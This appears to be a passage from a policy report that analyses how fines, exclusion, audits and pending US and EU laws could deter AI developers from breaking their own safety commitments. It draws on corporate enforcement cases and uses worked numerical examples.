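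### Exclusion from US health programmes

Medicare and Medicaid are public insurance programmes that mainly cover older Americans and those on low incomes. The inspector general of the US health department can exclude a person or company from these and other federal health programmes. The programmes then no longer pay for anything the excluded party supplies, orders or prescribes, as the law firm McDonald Hopkins explains in *OIG updates criteria for exclusion from federal health care programs*. A large drug company that was excluded would immediately lose many of its American customers.

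Exclusion is officially meant to protect federal health programmes and their patients from people and firms that have shown themselves untrustworthy, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register. It does so by incapacitating offenders, but the prospect of exclusion can also deter. The law requires the inspector general to exclude those convicted of certain crimes, usually for at least five years, and permits exclusion for other misconduct, such as paying kickbacks. Most of these exclusions are therefore long suspensions, although a third qualifying conviction makes exclusion permanent.

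A company has several chances to avoid or reverse exclusion. The inspector general's office (HHS OIG) first sends a notice and considers the company's reply. An excluded company can then appeal to an administrative law judge, a departmental board and finally the federal courts.

Large companies usually sign a corporate integrity agreement instead. They promise to train their staff, hire outside reviewers and report regularly to the inspector general, typically for five years. *OIG Describes Factors It Considers When Deciding On Sanctions* explains that the inspector general often considers exclusion unnecessary if a company accepts such an agreement. The idea goes back at least to draft criteria in the Federal Register (1997), which were meant to improve companies' later behaviour as well as guide exclusion decisions.

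Refusing an agreement doesn't always lead to exclusion either. ProviderTrust, a compliance company, describes a public list of parties that refused an agreement and that the inspector general considered a significant risk. The inspector general put them under "heightened scrutiny".

Pfizer, a repeat offender, signed three integrity agreements between 2004 and 2018. In 2004 its subsidiary Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty to promoting the epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses. The case cost $430 million, and Pfizer signed an integrity agreement. At the time, it was also promoting the painkiller Bextra for unapproved uses, and it continued until it withdrew the drug in 2005. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, less than three weeks of its revenue, over Bextra and other drugs. This was then the largest health-care fraud settlement in US history, and Pfizer signed a new agreement. In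 2018 it paid almost $24 million to settle allegations that it had used a charity to pay Medicare patients' share of the cost of its drugs, and it signed another agreement.

The guilty plea over Bextra should have led to Pfizer's exclusion. Griffin and Segal reported for CNN in *Feds found Pfizer too big to nail* (2010) that the plea came instead from a subsidiary that had never sold a drug, so excluding it did not reduce Pfizer's sales. Prosecutors told them that excluding Pfizer itself would have harmed patients and employees who had done nothing wrong.

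Pfizer's history shows that a company can break the law on a large scale while under an integrity agreement and still keep its access to the market. It doesn't prove that these agreements fail, because Pfizer might have broken the law more often without them, and the 2018 settlement was about a hundredth the size of the one in 2009. It also doesn't show how often companies reoffend, because Pfizer was picked as an example for having reoffended.

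### Barring contractors

The World Bank can bar companies from projects it finances if they commit fraud or corruption. Its standard sanction is debarment with conditional release, which normally lasts at least three years and ends only when the company has met the Bank's conditions. These usually include a working compliance programme. In 2013 the Bank barred a subsidiary of the Canadian engineering group SNC-Lavalin for ten years over bribery allegations. It ended the ban two years early, after the company had met the conditions.

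It is hard to tell from companies' later conduct whether debarment works. A barred company cannot defraud the Bank's projects, so a clean record during the ban doesn't show that the company was deterred. After the ban, only companies that passed the compliance review return, while those that failed it or closed drop out of the data, so a study of only the returning companies would overstate how well debarment works. A fairer test would compare companies that were barred on evidence just strong enough for a ban with companies that escaped one because the evidence against them fell just short.

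Firm size also matters in procurement. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999) found in *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* that when fraud investigations became public, the largest US defence contractors lost a much smaller share of their market value than smaller ones did. Investors may have expected the Pentagon to keep buying from firms it couldn't easily replace.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

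Arthur Andersen was one of five accounting firms that audited most large American companies, including the energy company Enron. In March 2002, after Enron's collapse, federal prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm in June. The court fined it only $500,000, but federal rules bar convicted firms from auditing public companies. Andersen stopped auditing them by the end of August, though many clients had left before the verdict. The firm had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron.

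In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury what the crime required. The ruling did not establish that Andersen was innocent, and it came too late to help the firm. The government could have refunded a fine, and a suspended firm with enough reserves might have reopened.

Andersen's clients also had fewer firms to choose from. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2003 that the four remaining large firms audited companies that made 99 percent of all public company sales. If another of the four had been excluded, some companies would have struggled to find an auditor that did not already do other work for them.

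Prosecutors faced a similar choice in 2005, when KPMG, one of the four remaining large accounting firms, admitted that it had helped clients evade taxes. KPMG paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it kept to the terms. It stayed in business. The two cases are not a clean comparison of exclusion with a fine, because KPMG's conduct was different from Andersen's and it cooperated with prosecutors. But by then prosecutors had seen what a conviction could do to an accounting firm, and losing KPMG would have left only three large ones.

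### A $5 billion fine on Facebook

In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about their privacy, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it not to do so again. In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken that order, for example by letting app developers collect data about users' friends. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty at the time. It also accepted a new 20-year order that required it to create an independent privacy committee on its board, undergo regular outside assessments and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally certify its compliance.

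The fine equalled about 9 percent of Facebook's revenue and 23 percent of its profit in 2018, but less than 1 percent of its market value. Facebook could easily pay, so limited liability did not restrict the fine, and the FTC could in principle have asked for much more. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought the penalty and the new restrictions were too weak to change a business that profits from personal data.

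Facebook's revenue rose by 27 percent in 2019. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, now called Meta, had violated the new order too. It said the outside assessor had found serious gaps in the privacy programme, and that some apps had kept receiving users' data until mid-2020 despite Facebook's promise to cut them off. The agency proposed to ban Meta from profiting from data about minors. Meta disputed the allegations and challenged the proceedings in court.

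No one can say what Facebook would have done without the fine. Some of the conduct that the FTC complained about in 2023 had begun before the settlement. The new order also required outside assessments, which made the FTC more likely to learn of any remaining problems, so a rise in reported breaches can mean that monitoring has improved. Even so, the case does not support the idea that a fine deters because its dollar amount is large. To judge whether $5 billion was enough, one would need to know what Facebook gained from the breach.

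### How often large firms lose their market

The health inspector general excludes more than 2,000 people and businesses in a typical year. Most are individuals, such as nurses who have lost their licences, and the businesses are mostly small. Large drug companies often break the law too, but the 22 that paid penalties between 2003 and 2016 stayed in the market. They were among 26 large companies studied in *Financial Penalties Imposed on Large Pharmaceutical Firms for Illegal Activities* (Arnold, Stewart and Beck, 2020), and their penalties totalled about $33 billion.

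A criminal conviction rarely destroys a large company either. Markoff (2013), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, looked for publicly traded companies that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. (Andersen was a partnership with no traded shares.) Markoff concludes that prosecutors worry too much about causing another collapse. But prosecutors choose which companies to charge and may have spared those that a conviction would have ruined, so the finding doesn't show that KPMG, for instance, would have survived a conviction.

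The government detected and punished the large drug companies' offences many times without excluding them. Their cases therefore don't fit the explanation, from Abreu's theory, that a penalty can be rarely used because it deters well. A company that watches these cases learns that exclusion is unlikely even after a serious offence.

In the earlier model of a developer and a regulator, certain exclusion deters breaches that would gain the developer up to $43.8 million. If the developer sees only a 2 percent chance that the regulator will actually exclude it, the limit falls to about $1.7 million, or about two weeks' profit. A $4 million fine that the regulator always collected would deter as much as that 2 percent chance of exclusion.

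The threat of exclusion still has some force in negotiations, where it has mostly served to make firms that the public depends on accept finite penalties. A drug company that faces even a small risk of losing Medicare sales has good reason to accept a large fine and years of outside reviews, and KPMG had similar reasons to accept a monitor. Smaller firms can't count on the same leniency, so if an AI regulator followed this pattern, its threat would be most credible against the developers whose products customers could most easily replace.

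## What audits of AI developers can detect

Deterrence depends on the gap between an audit's detection rate and its false alarm rate. The running example uses a detection rate of 50 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. No published study appears to have measured either rate for AI developers, so it is unclear how realistic those figures are.

Two auditors who examined the same developer separately could provide a rough estimate of the share of breaches that an audit detects. If the second found ten breaches and the first had found six of those ten, the estimated detection rate for the first auditor would be 60 percent. The true rate would be lower if both auditors tended to miss the same breaches, which is likely when the developer decides what they see.

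### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out.) Trump published the two-page text on his social network, Truth Social. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

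1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
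4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open whether the measures could later become law. For now, Mascellino reports, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. It has no penalty and no enforcer. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). But the accord contains no legal duty for either body to enforce.

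The external audit could produce useful evidence, but under the accord the auditor judges whether the company's controls work, not whether it kept each of its published commitments. The auditor also reports to the board committee. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they answer to shareholders, who may profit from a breach.

Earlier White House pledges, from July 2023, also included third-party testing. The radio station WFDD noted at the time that there was no clear outline of who would do the testing or how the testers would be chosen. The accord is clearer about who reports to whom, but it doesn't name an auditor.

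### Evaluators inside the companies

According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), outside researchers usually step in only after something has gone wrong. The policy proposal would place independent examiners inside AI companies, and two developers moved toward this arrangement in the autumn of 2026.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees'. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

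In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

METR had less access in its earlier reviews of Anthropic. To review a pilot risk report, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report.

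Anthropic supplied all of this non-public evidence, so METR could judge whether it supported Anthropic's conclusions but had little chance of finding a document that nobody mentioned. Evaluators who can search for themselves and talk to staff should catch more. It's too early to say how much more, because both programmes are only weeks old.

Embedded evaluators also differ from compliance auditors in that they assess how risky a model is, rather than whether its developer kept its commitments. METR might judge a model safe even though the developer skipped a test it had promised to run, or dangerous even though the developer kept every promise. A regulator that wanted to punish breaches would have to ask the evaluators to report on compliance as well as risk.

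### Who sees the findings

A finding that stays inside the company is not a public signal, so customers, rivals and regulators cannot react to a breach if the developer removes the only sentence that reveals it. It helps if the evaluator can say that something is missing. METR, for instance, tries to mark where its conclusions rely on non-public evidence and includes a separate statement about redactions.

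Delaying a finding weakens deterrence less than redacting it does, as long as the finding eventually comes out. With a quarterly discount factor (δ) of 0.95, a penalty that arrives two quarters late loses about 10 percent of its deterrent effect. But in a race that may end within months, the penalty could arrive after the race is over. Such a delay also wouldn't bring the benefit of reviewing several rounds of evidence together, because the developer would already know the results.

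Anthropic likened its METR evaluators to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks. The analogy is imperfect because bank examiners work for an agency that can demand documents and penalise the bank, whereas METR is there by invitation and cannot penalise anyone. METR can publish most of what it finds, while bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential. A finding doesn't have to be public if it goes to a regulator that is committed to act on it. Publication matters much more under a voluntary arrangement, where any response has to come from customers, investors or rivals.

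The US government has kept some of its evaluation process secret. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would know how the government vets new models. A month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Outsiders who don't know the standard can't tell whether a developer met it, even if they know the test results.

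### Scores based on public information

Researchers without inside access have to rely on what companies disclose. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against eight pledges from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score for that pledge was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero.

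A company with a zero may protect its weights well but not disclose how, partly to avoid helping thieves, so the 11 zeros aren't necessarily 11 breaches. If eight of the 11 companies had done this, a regulator that fined all 11 would wrongly fine eight. A high score can also mislead, because a company may describe a safeguard that it doesn't use consistently. Such scores are most reliable when the pledge is a promise to disclose something.

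### Which commitments an auditor can check

Some commitments are easy to audit. If a developer promised to publish a safety report before each release, the auditor only has to compare two dates. Checking whether a developer ran a named set of tests is harder, because the auditor needs internal records, which may be incomplete. A promise of "adequate safeguards" is harder still to check, because two competent auditors could examine the same safeguards and disagree about whether they are adequate.

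The hardest commitments to audit are those that nobody could be caught breaking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists a pledge to develop AI that helps with tasks such as tackling climate change and detecting cancer early. Almost any developer could cite something it had done as evidence that it had kept this pledge.

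The table applies the running example, in which a developer gains $12 million from a breach, to three kinds of commitment. The error rates are invented to show the pattern, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Commitment | Breaches flagged | Compliant quarters flagged | Fine needed | Largest gain that any penalty deters | Average time before exclusion by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report before release | 95% | 1% | 13.4 | 150 | 25 years |
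| Run a named set of tests | 50% | 5% | 28.1 | 43.8 | 5 years |
| Keep safeguards adequate | 50% | 30% | None is enough | 5.7 | 10 months |

A fixed fine suits the first kind of commitment very well, because the fine can be barely larger than the gain from the breach and honest developers almost never pay it. A fixed fine also suits the second kind if the records are good.

Deterring breaches of a commitment to "adequate safeguards" would take a fine of about $63 million. But a developer that expected to be flagged in 30 percent of quarters whatever it did would leave the market rather than pay more than about $30 million. Excluding it would not work either. If an audit finds safeguards inadequate, a regulator can still order the developer to fix specific faults, and then fine it if it ignores the order. It is much easier to check whether a developer carried out a specific order than whether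 its safeguards are adequate.

The regulator could also require a second opinion and impose a penalty only when two auditors both found the safeguards inadequate. If their errors were unrelated, they would both flag 25 percent of breaches and 9 percent of compliant quarters. The largest gain that a penalty could deter would almost double, to $11.2 million, even though the auditors would miss more breaches. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because auditors who interpret a vague word the same way make the same mistakes.

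The best remedy is a clearer commitment. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels and specify the safeguards for each, as they already do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. An auditor could then check for the listed safeguards instead of judging which safeguards are adequate. The list would need frequent updates, because a developer could satisfy an old list and still be unsafe.

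Even a simple commitment needs careful definitions. The 2023 pledges included publishing reports on significant new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but published the first safety report on it about three weeks later. Critics accused Google of breaking its pledge, while Google maintained that the release was experimental. They disagreed about what counted as a "release", not about the dates. If the pledge had covered any model that the public can use, an auditor could have settled the question quickly by comparing the two dates.

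Some commitments in the White House accord are easier to audit than others. An auditor can easily check whether a company has an independent board committee and an external auditor, but must use judgement to decide whether it has the "robust internal controls" that Duball quotes from the plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

If a regulator fined only the breaches that are easy to prove, developers would publish their reports on time and hold their committee meetings. This would help, because late or missing reports make other breaches harder to find. But a developer usually saves far more by weakening its safeguards than by not publishing a report, and it might move staff from safety work to paperwork if only paperwork breaches were fined.

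### Who pays the auditor

Auditors have a reason to overlook breaches when the companies they audit can replace them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but 59 percent did, so the auditors reported at most 12 percent of the violators.

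For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

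If auditors of AI developers also caught only 12 percent of breaches, the fine needed in the running example would rise from $28.1 million to about $105 million, even with no false alarms. AI evaluators may well do better than that. METR relies on donations, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It doesn't depend on fees from any one developer, but it does need developers to grant it access, and they could refuse to invite it back after a harsh report.

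*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US stockbrokers. Its members must pay fees to fund it but cannot choose their own examiner, and it can fine, suspend or expel them. A draft bill in the US House would have the government license auditors. Licensing could remove bad auditors, but would not by itself stop developers from choosing the most lenient licensed one.

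### Who controls access

If an auditor could see only a random half of a developer's records, the fine needed to deter a breach might double, as it did when the regulator audited only half of all quarters. But a developer that controls access chooses which records to withhold. If it can hide the records of a breach, the auditor is no more likely to flag it than to flag a compliant developer, so even the threat of exclusion won't deter it.

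A regulator can treat a refusal of access as a breach. An auditor can record the request and the refusal, so the regulator would rarely penalise a developer that had not refused. The penalty should be at least as heavy as the one for the breach that the records might reveal, or the developer would do better to refuse. The regulator and the developer also need to agree in advance on a list of what the auditor may see. A METR post from July 2026 sets out the questions that an outside investigation of an AI incident should answer and the access it might require.

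Developers have good reasons to refuse some requests from auditors. For example, copying model weights to an auditor's computer would give thieves another place to steal them from. The auditor could often inspect sensitive material on the company's premises instead of taking a copy. Somebody other than the developer would have to decide which refusals are justified.

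## The penalties in AI law and the breaches they could deter

California can fine large AI developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks. New York will be able to do so from January 2027, and two proposals in Congress would extend the idea nationwide. The European Union can impose much larger fines, but for breaking its AI Act rather than a developer's own promises. None of these laws and proposals lets a regulator permanently ban a developer for breaking a commitment.

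### Fines and recalls in the European Union

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission can fine the company under Article 101 up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. To do so, the Commission must find that the company intentionally or negligently broke an obligation in the Act, withheld or falsified information, refused access to a model, or ignored a measure under Article 93.

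Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A restriction works like a suspension, and a recall with no end date works like exclusion. But both apply to a model, so the company can keep selling its others.

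The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but it doesn't make their published frameworks binding. Two provisions give voluntary promises some legal weight. When the Commission sets a fine, it takes into account what the company promised under the Act's code of practice. If the Commission is considering a measure against a company and the company offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that offer binding.

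### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to follow its framework, failing to publish a required document, making false statements about catastrophic risk and failing to report a serious safety incident.

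New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law follows California's approach, including the penalty for a developer that breaks its own framework, and the state attorney general will enforce it. The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026.

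Under laws like these, a developer can avoid a penalty by changing its framework instead of breaking it. For example, a developer that wants to skip a promised test could withdraw the promise first. California requires developers to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a major change. Larger fines would make such changes more tempting, unless the law also sets a minimum that every framework must meet.

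### Proposals in Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's rules for frontier models closely follow the state laws. Section 111 would require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Section 112 would require them to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to check whether they had followed the framework and whether it was good enough.

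Under both sections, a court could fine a developer up to $1 million per violation and count each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who joined the scheme could sue and could seek an injunction, a court order to comply. Refusing the auditor access would itself be a violation, as recommended in the previous section of this report. Both sections would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

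In July the two sponsors turned the core of the draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives. It keeps the $1 million daily fine, has no expiry date and lets the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. It also separates the two kinds of check:

- **Compliance.** A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with its framework. The auditor's pay can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor.
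- **Adequacy.** A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that this covers roughly five companies.

The second check involves the kind of vague standard that auditors apply inconsistently, and the bill sets no fine when the organization judges a developer's safeguards inadequate. It does fine a developer for not hiring the organization, denying it access or not responding to its report.

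The bill would also replace much of state AI law, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the bill does not make this conditional on the federal rules remaining in force. If a court struck down the federal duties, the states might still be unable to enforce their own, leaving developers subject to neither set of fines.

A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Penalties would be up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that Schatz wants Congress to act before something "horrifying" happens.

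Other bills would attach conditions to a model's release. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal evaluation programme and bar developers from releasing a covered model without complying with it. Developers would owe at least $1 million for each day they broke this rule. Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model 21 days before release. Both bills would make release conditional on taking part in a review, which is a weaker requirement than passing one.

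### What an early release is worth

Developers don't publish what an earlier release is worth to them, so any estimate must rest on assumptions. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, keeps half of any additional revenue as profit, and can release a model early by skipping tests it promised to run.

| Effect of the early release | Extra revenue | Gain from breach |
|---|---|---|
| One week early, with sales 1% higher that week | $9.6 million | $4.8 million |
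| Six weeks early, with sales 5% higher for those weeks | $288 million | $144 million |
| Six weeks early, winning customers who raise sales by 10% for a year | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The gain could be below this range if customers hardly noticed the new AI model, or far above it if the release helped decide a race like those in the formal models.

The audit in the running example flags 50 percent of breaches and 5 percent of compliant quarters, so before discounting, a fine deters gains of up to 45 percent of its size. The next table applies this percentage to the largest fine under each rule. It assumes that every flag leads to that fine and that a daily fine runs for 42 days unless the table gives another period.

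| Rule | Largest fine | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.45 million |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.35 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $10.5 million | $4.7 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $42 million | $18.9 million |
| FRONTIER Act, 365 days | $365 million | $164 million |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $675 million |

California's fine for a single violation could not deter a breach that yields even the smallest gain in the first table. The European fine could easily deter a breach that yields the middle gain, but not one that yields $2.5 billion. Because the European fine grows with revenue, it deters breaches worth up to 1.35 percent of annual revenue, or about five days' revenue, at any company large enough for the 3 percent limit to apply.

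Fixed fines work better on smaller developers. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the same assumptions give gains of about $48,000, $1.4 million and $25 million. California's fine could deter the breach with the smallest gain, and New York's fine for a repeat violation is slightly too small to deter the breach with the middle gain.

They also work better for duties that are easy to check. With the error rates assumed in the previous section for the duty to publish a safety report, a $1 million fine deters breaches that gain the developer up to $940,000. That is probably much more than a developer saves by publishing late, unless the report would reveal something embarrassing.

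All the figures in the second table are upper limits. If courts imposed a tenth of the maximum, or prosecutors acted on one flag in ten, each rule would deter only a tenth as much.

### How to count violations

The number of violations can matter more than the fine for each one. Suppose a developer sells ten models, skips the promised tests for all of them, and corrects this after 42 days. If fines are limited to $1 million per violation, a court could count the violations in four ways.

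| Method of counting | Violations | Largest fine | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision to skip tests | 1 | $1 million | $0.45 million |
| Each model | 10 | $10 million | $4.5 million |
| Each day | 42 | $42 million | $18.9 million |
| Each model on each day | 420 | $420 million | $189 million |

Counting by model also matches the size of the offence, since skipping ten sets of tests usually saves more than skipping one.

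The federal proposals settle part of this by counting each day on which a violation "continues", but they don't specify how long a skipped test continues to be a violation. A court might decide that the violation happened only on the day of the release, which would limit the penalty to $1 million, or that it lasted until the developer ran the test, which could be a year later. A clearer law would define the violation as keeping an untested model on the market.

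Daily fines partly make up for slow audits, because a breach that an auditor finds after a year can bring a fine almost nine times as large as it would if found after six weeks. Daily fines also give a developer a reason to stop an ongoing breach, whereas a single fixed fine costs the same however long the breach lasts.

This matters most for breaches that save money every day, such as weak security for a model's weights. A daily fine of $1 million deters breaches that save up to $450,000 a day, or $164 million over a year. A single fine of $1 million would not deter a developer that saved $450,000 a day and expected the breach to last two days.

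A daily fine may accumulate too slowly to deter a breach that brings a one-off gain. Deterring the $144 million gain takes a fine of $320 million, or 320 days at $1 million a day. Deterring the $2.5 billion gain would take more than 15 years of daily fines. If every false alarm also led to a $320 million fine, a compliant developer would lose an average of $16 million per audit.

### Taking a model off the market

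The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after finding again that the danger remained, and would have to lift it once the danger had passed. Anthropic has proposed a bill with a similar threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

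This suspension depends on whether a model is dangerous, not on whether its developer broke a promise, so it mainly protects the public. A developer that skipped its tests would keep its model on the market unless someone could show that the model was about to cause a catastrophe, and even a developer that ran every test could have its model suspended if it turned out to be dangerous.

The threat of suspension could still deter some breaches, because untested models are more likely to be dangerous. If half the revenue of the $50 billion developer depended on the suspended model, a 90-day order would cost it about $3.1 billion in profit. If skipping the tests raised the chance of such an order by one percentage point, that risk would deter breaches that gained the developer up to $31 million, compared with $18.9 million for the bill's ordinary fine over six weeks.

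A developer could, however, ignore the order and keep selling the model. The fine is up to $10 million a day, but the model would earn about $34 million a day, so the developer would make money even after paying the fine. To deal with this, the bill also lets the attorney general obtain an injunction, and anyone who wilfully breaks the order faces up to ten years in prison.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would set a fine of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model outside the evaluation programme. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the fine would hurt it only if courts went far above the minimum. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* nevertheless calls the fine high enough to hurt even the largest companies.

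Warner's bill has a different weakness, which is that a developer could launch a model early without paying a fine. The fine is at least $100,000 a day, but the attorney general must first give the developer seven days to correct the violation, which requires withdrawing the model and giving the National Security Agency access. If the developer then waits the usual 21 days and releases the model again, it will have spent as long off the market as if it had waited in the first place. Interrupting its customers' service would hurt the developer, but perhaps by less than it gained from launching before a rival.

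A restriction in the EU would be harsher. Suppose the $50 billion developer earns a fifth of its revenue there and half of that depends on one model. Losing the EU market for that model would cost it $2.5 billion a year in profit, which would equal the maximum fine after about seven months. The Commission could also restrict a model first and then fine the developer if it didn't comply.

### The case for fines and the case for licences

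Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want rules that don't slow American developers down. Obernolte argues that regulation must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Fines suit this aim because they let developers release models without waiting for permission and let customers keep using a product after a breach.

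A licensing agency would need enough experts to judge new models quickly, and its delays would also hurt developers that had done nothing wrong. In the six-week example, each week of delay costs $24 million. Industry has resisted even mandatory audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports concerns that the June draft's audits and data sharing would put trade secrets at risk.

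In the best-known call for licences, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. Representative Ro Khanna has called for certification of new models, along with liability and criminal penalties for companies, according to Semafor. Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

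Many critics of the current approach distrust rules that companies write for themselves. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that the government, not AI companies, should set binding standards, and asked for mandatory independent audits. They did not ask for licences, but their objection applies to any law that only makes developers keep their own promises, since a developer can choose to promise very little. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

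The deterrence condition gives another reason to require approval before release. Anyone can see that a model is on sale without a licence, whereas a skipped test may be hidden in a developer's records. If the regulator catches nearly every unlicensed release and makes hardly any false accusations, a fine slightly above $144 million is enough to deter a breach that would bring the middle gain, compared with $320 million when an audit has to uncover the skipped test. A developer also has less reason to skip tests if it needs the results to get its licence.

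Licensing, however, only moves the errors to the decision to grant the licence, because an official may approve a dangerous model because of misleading test results or hold back a safe one. A licence for public releases would also not cover models that a developer uses only internally, and much of a race may involve those models.

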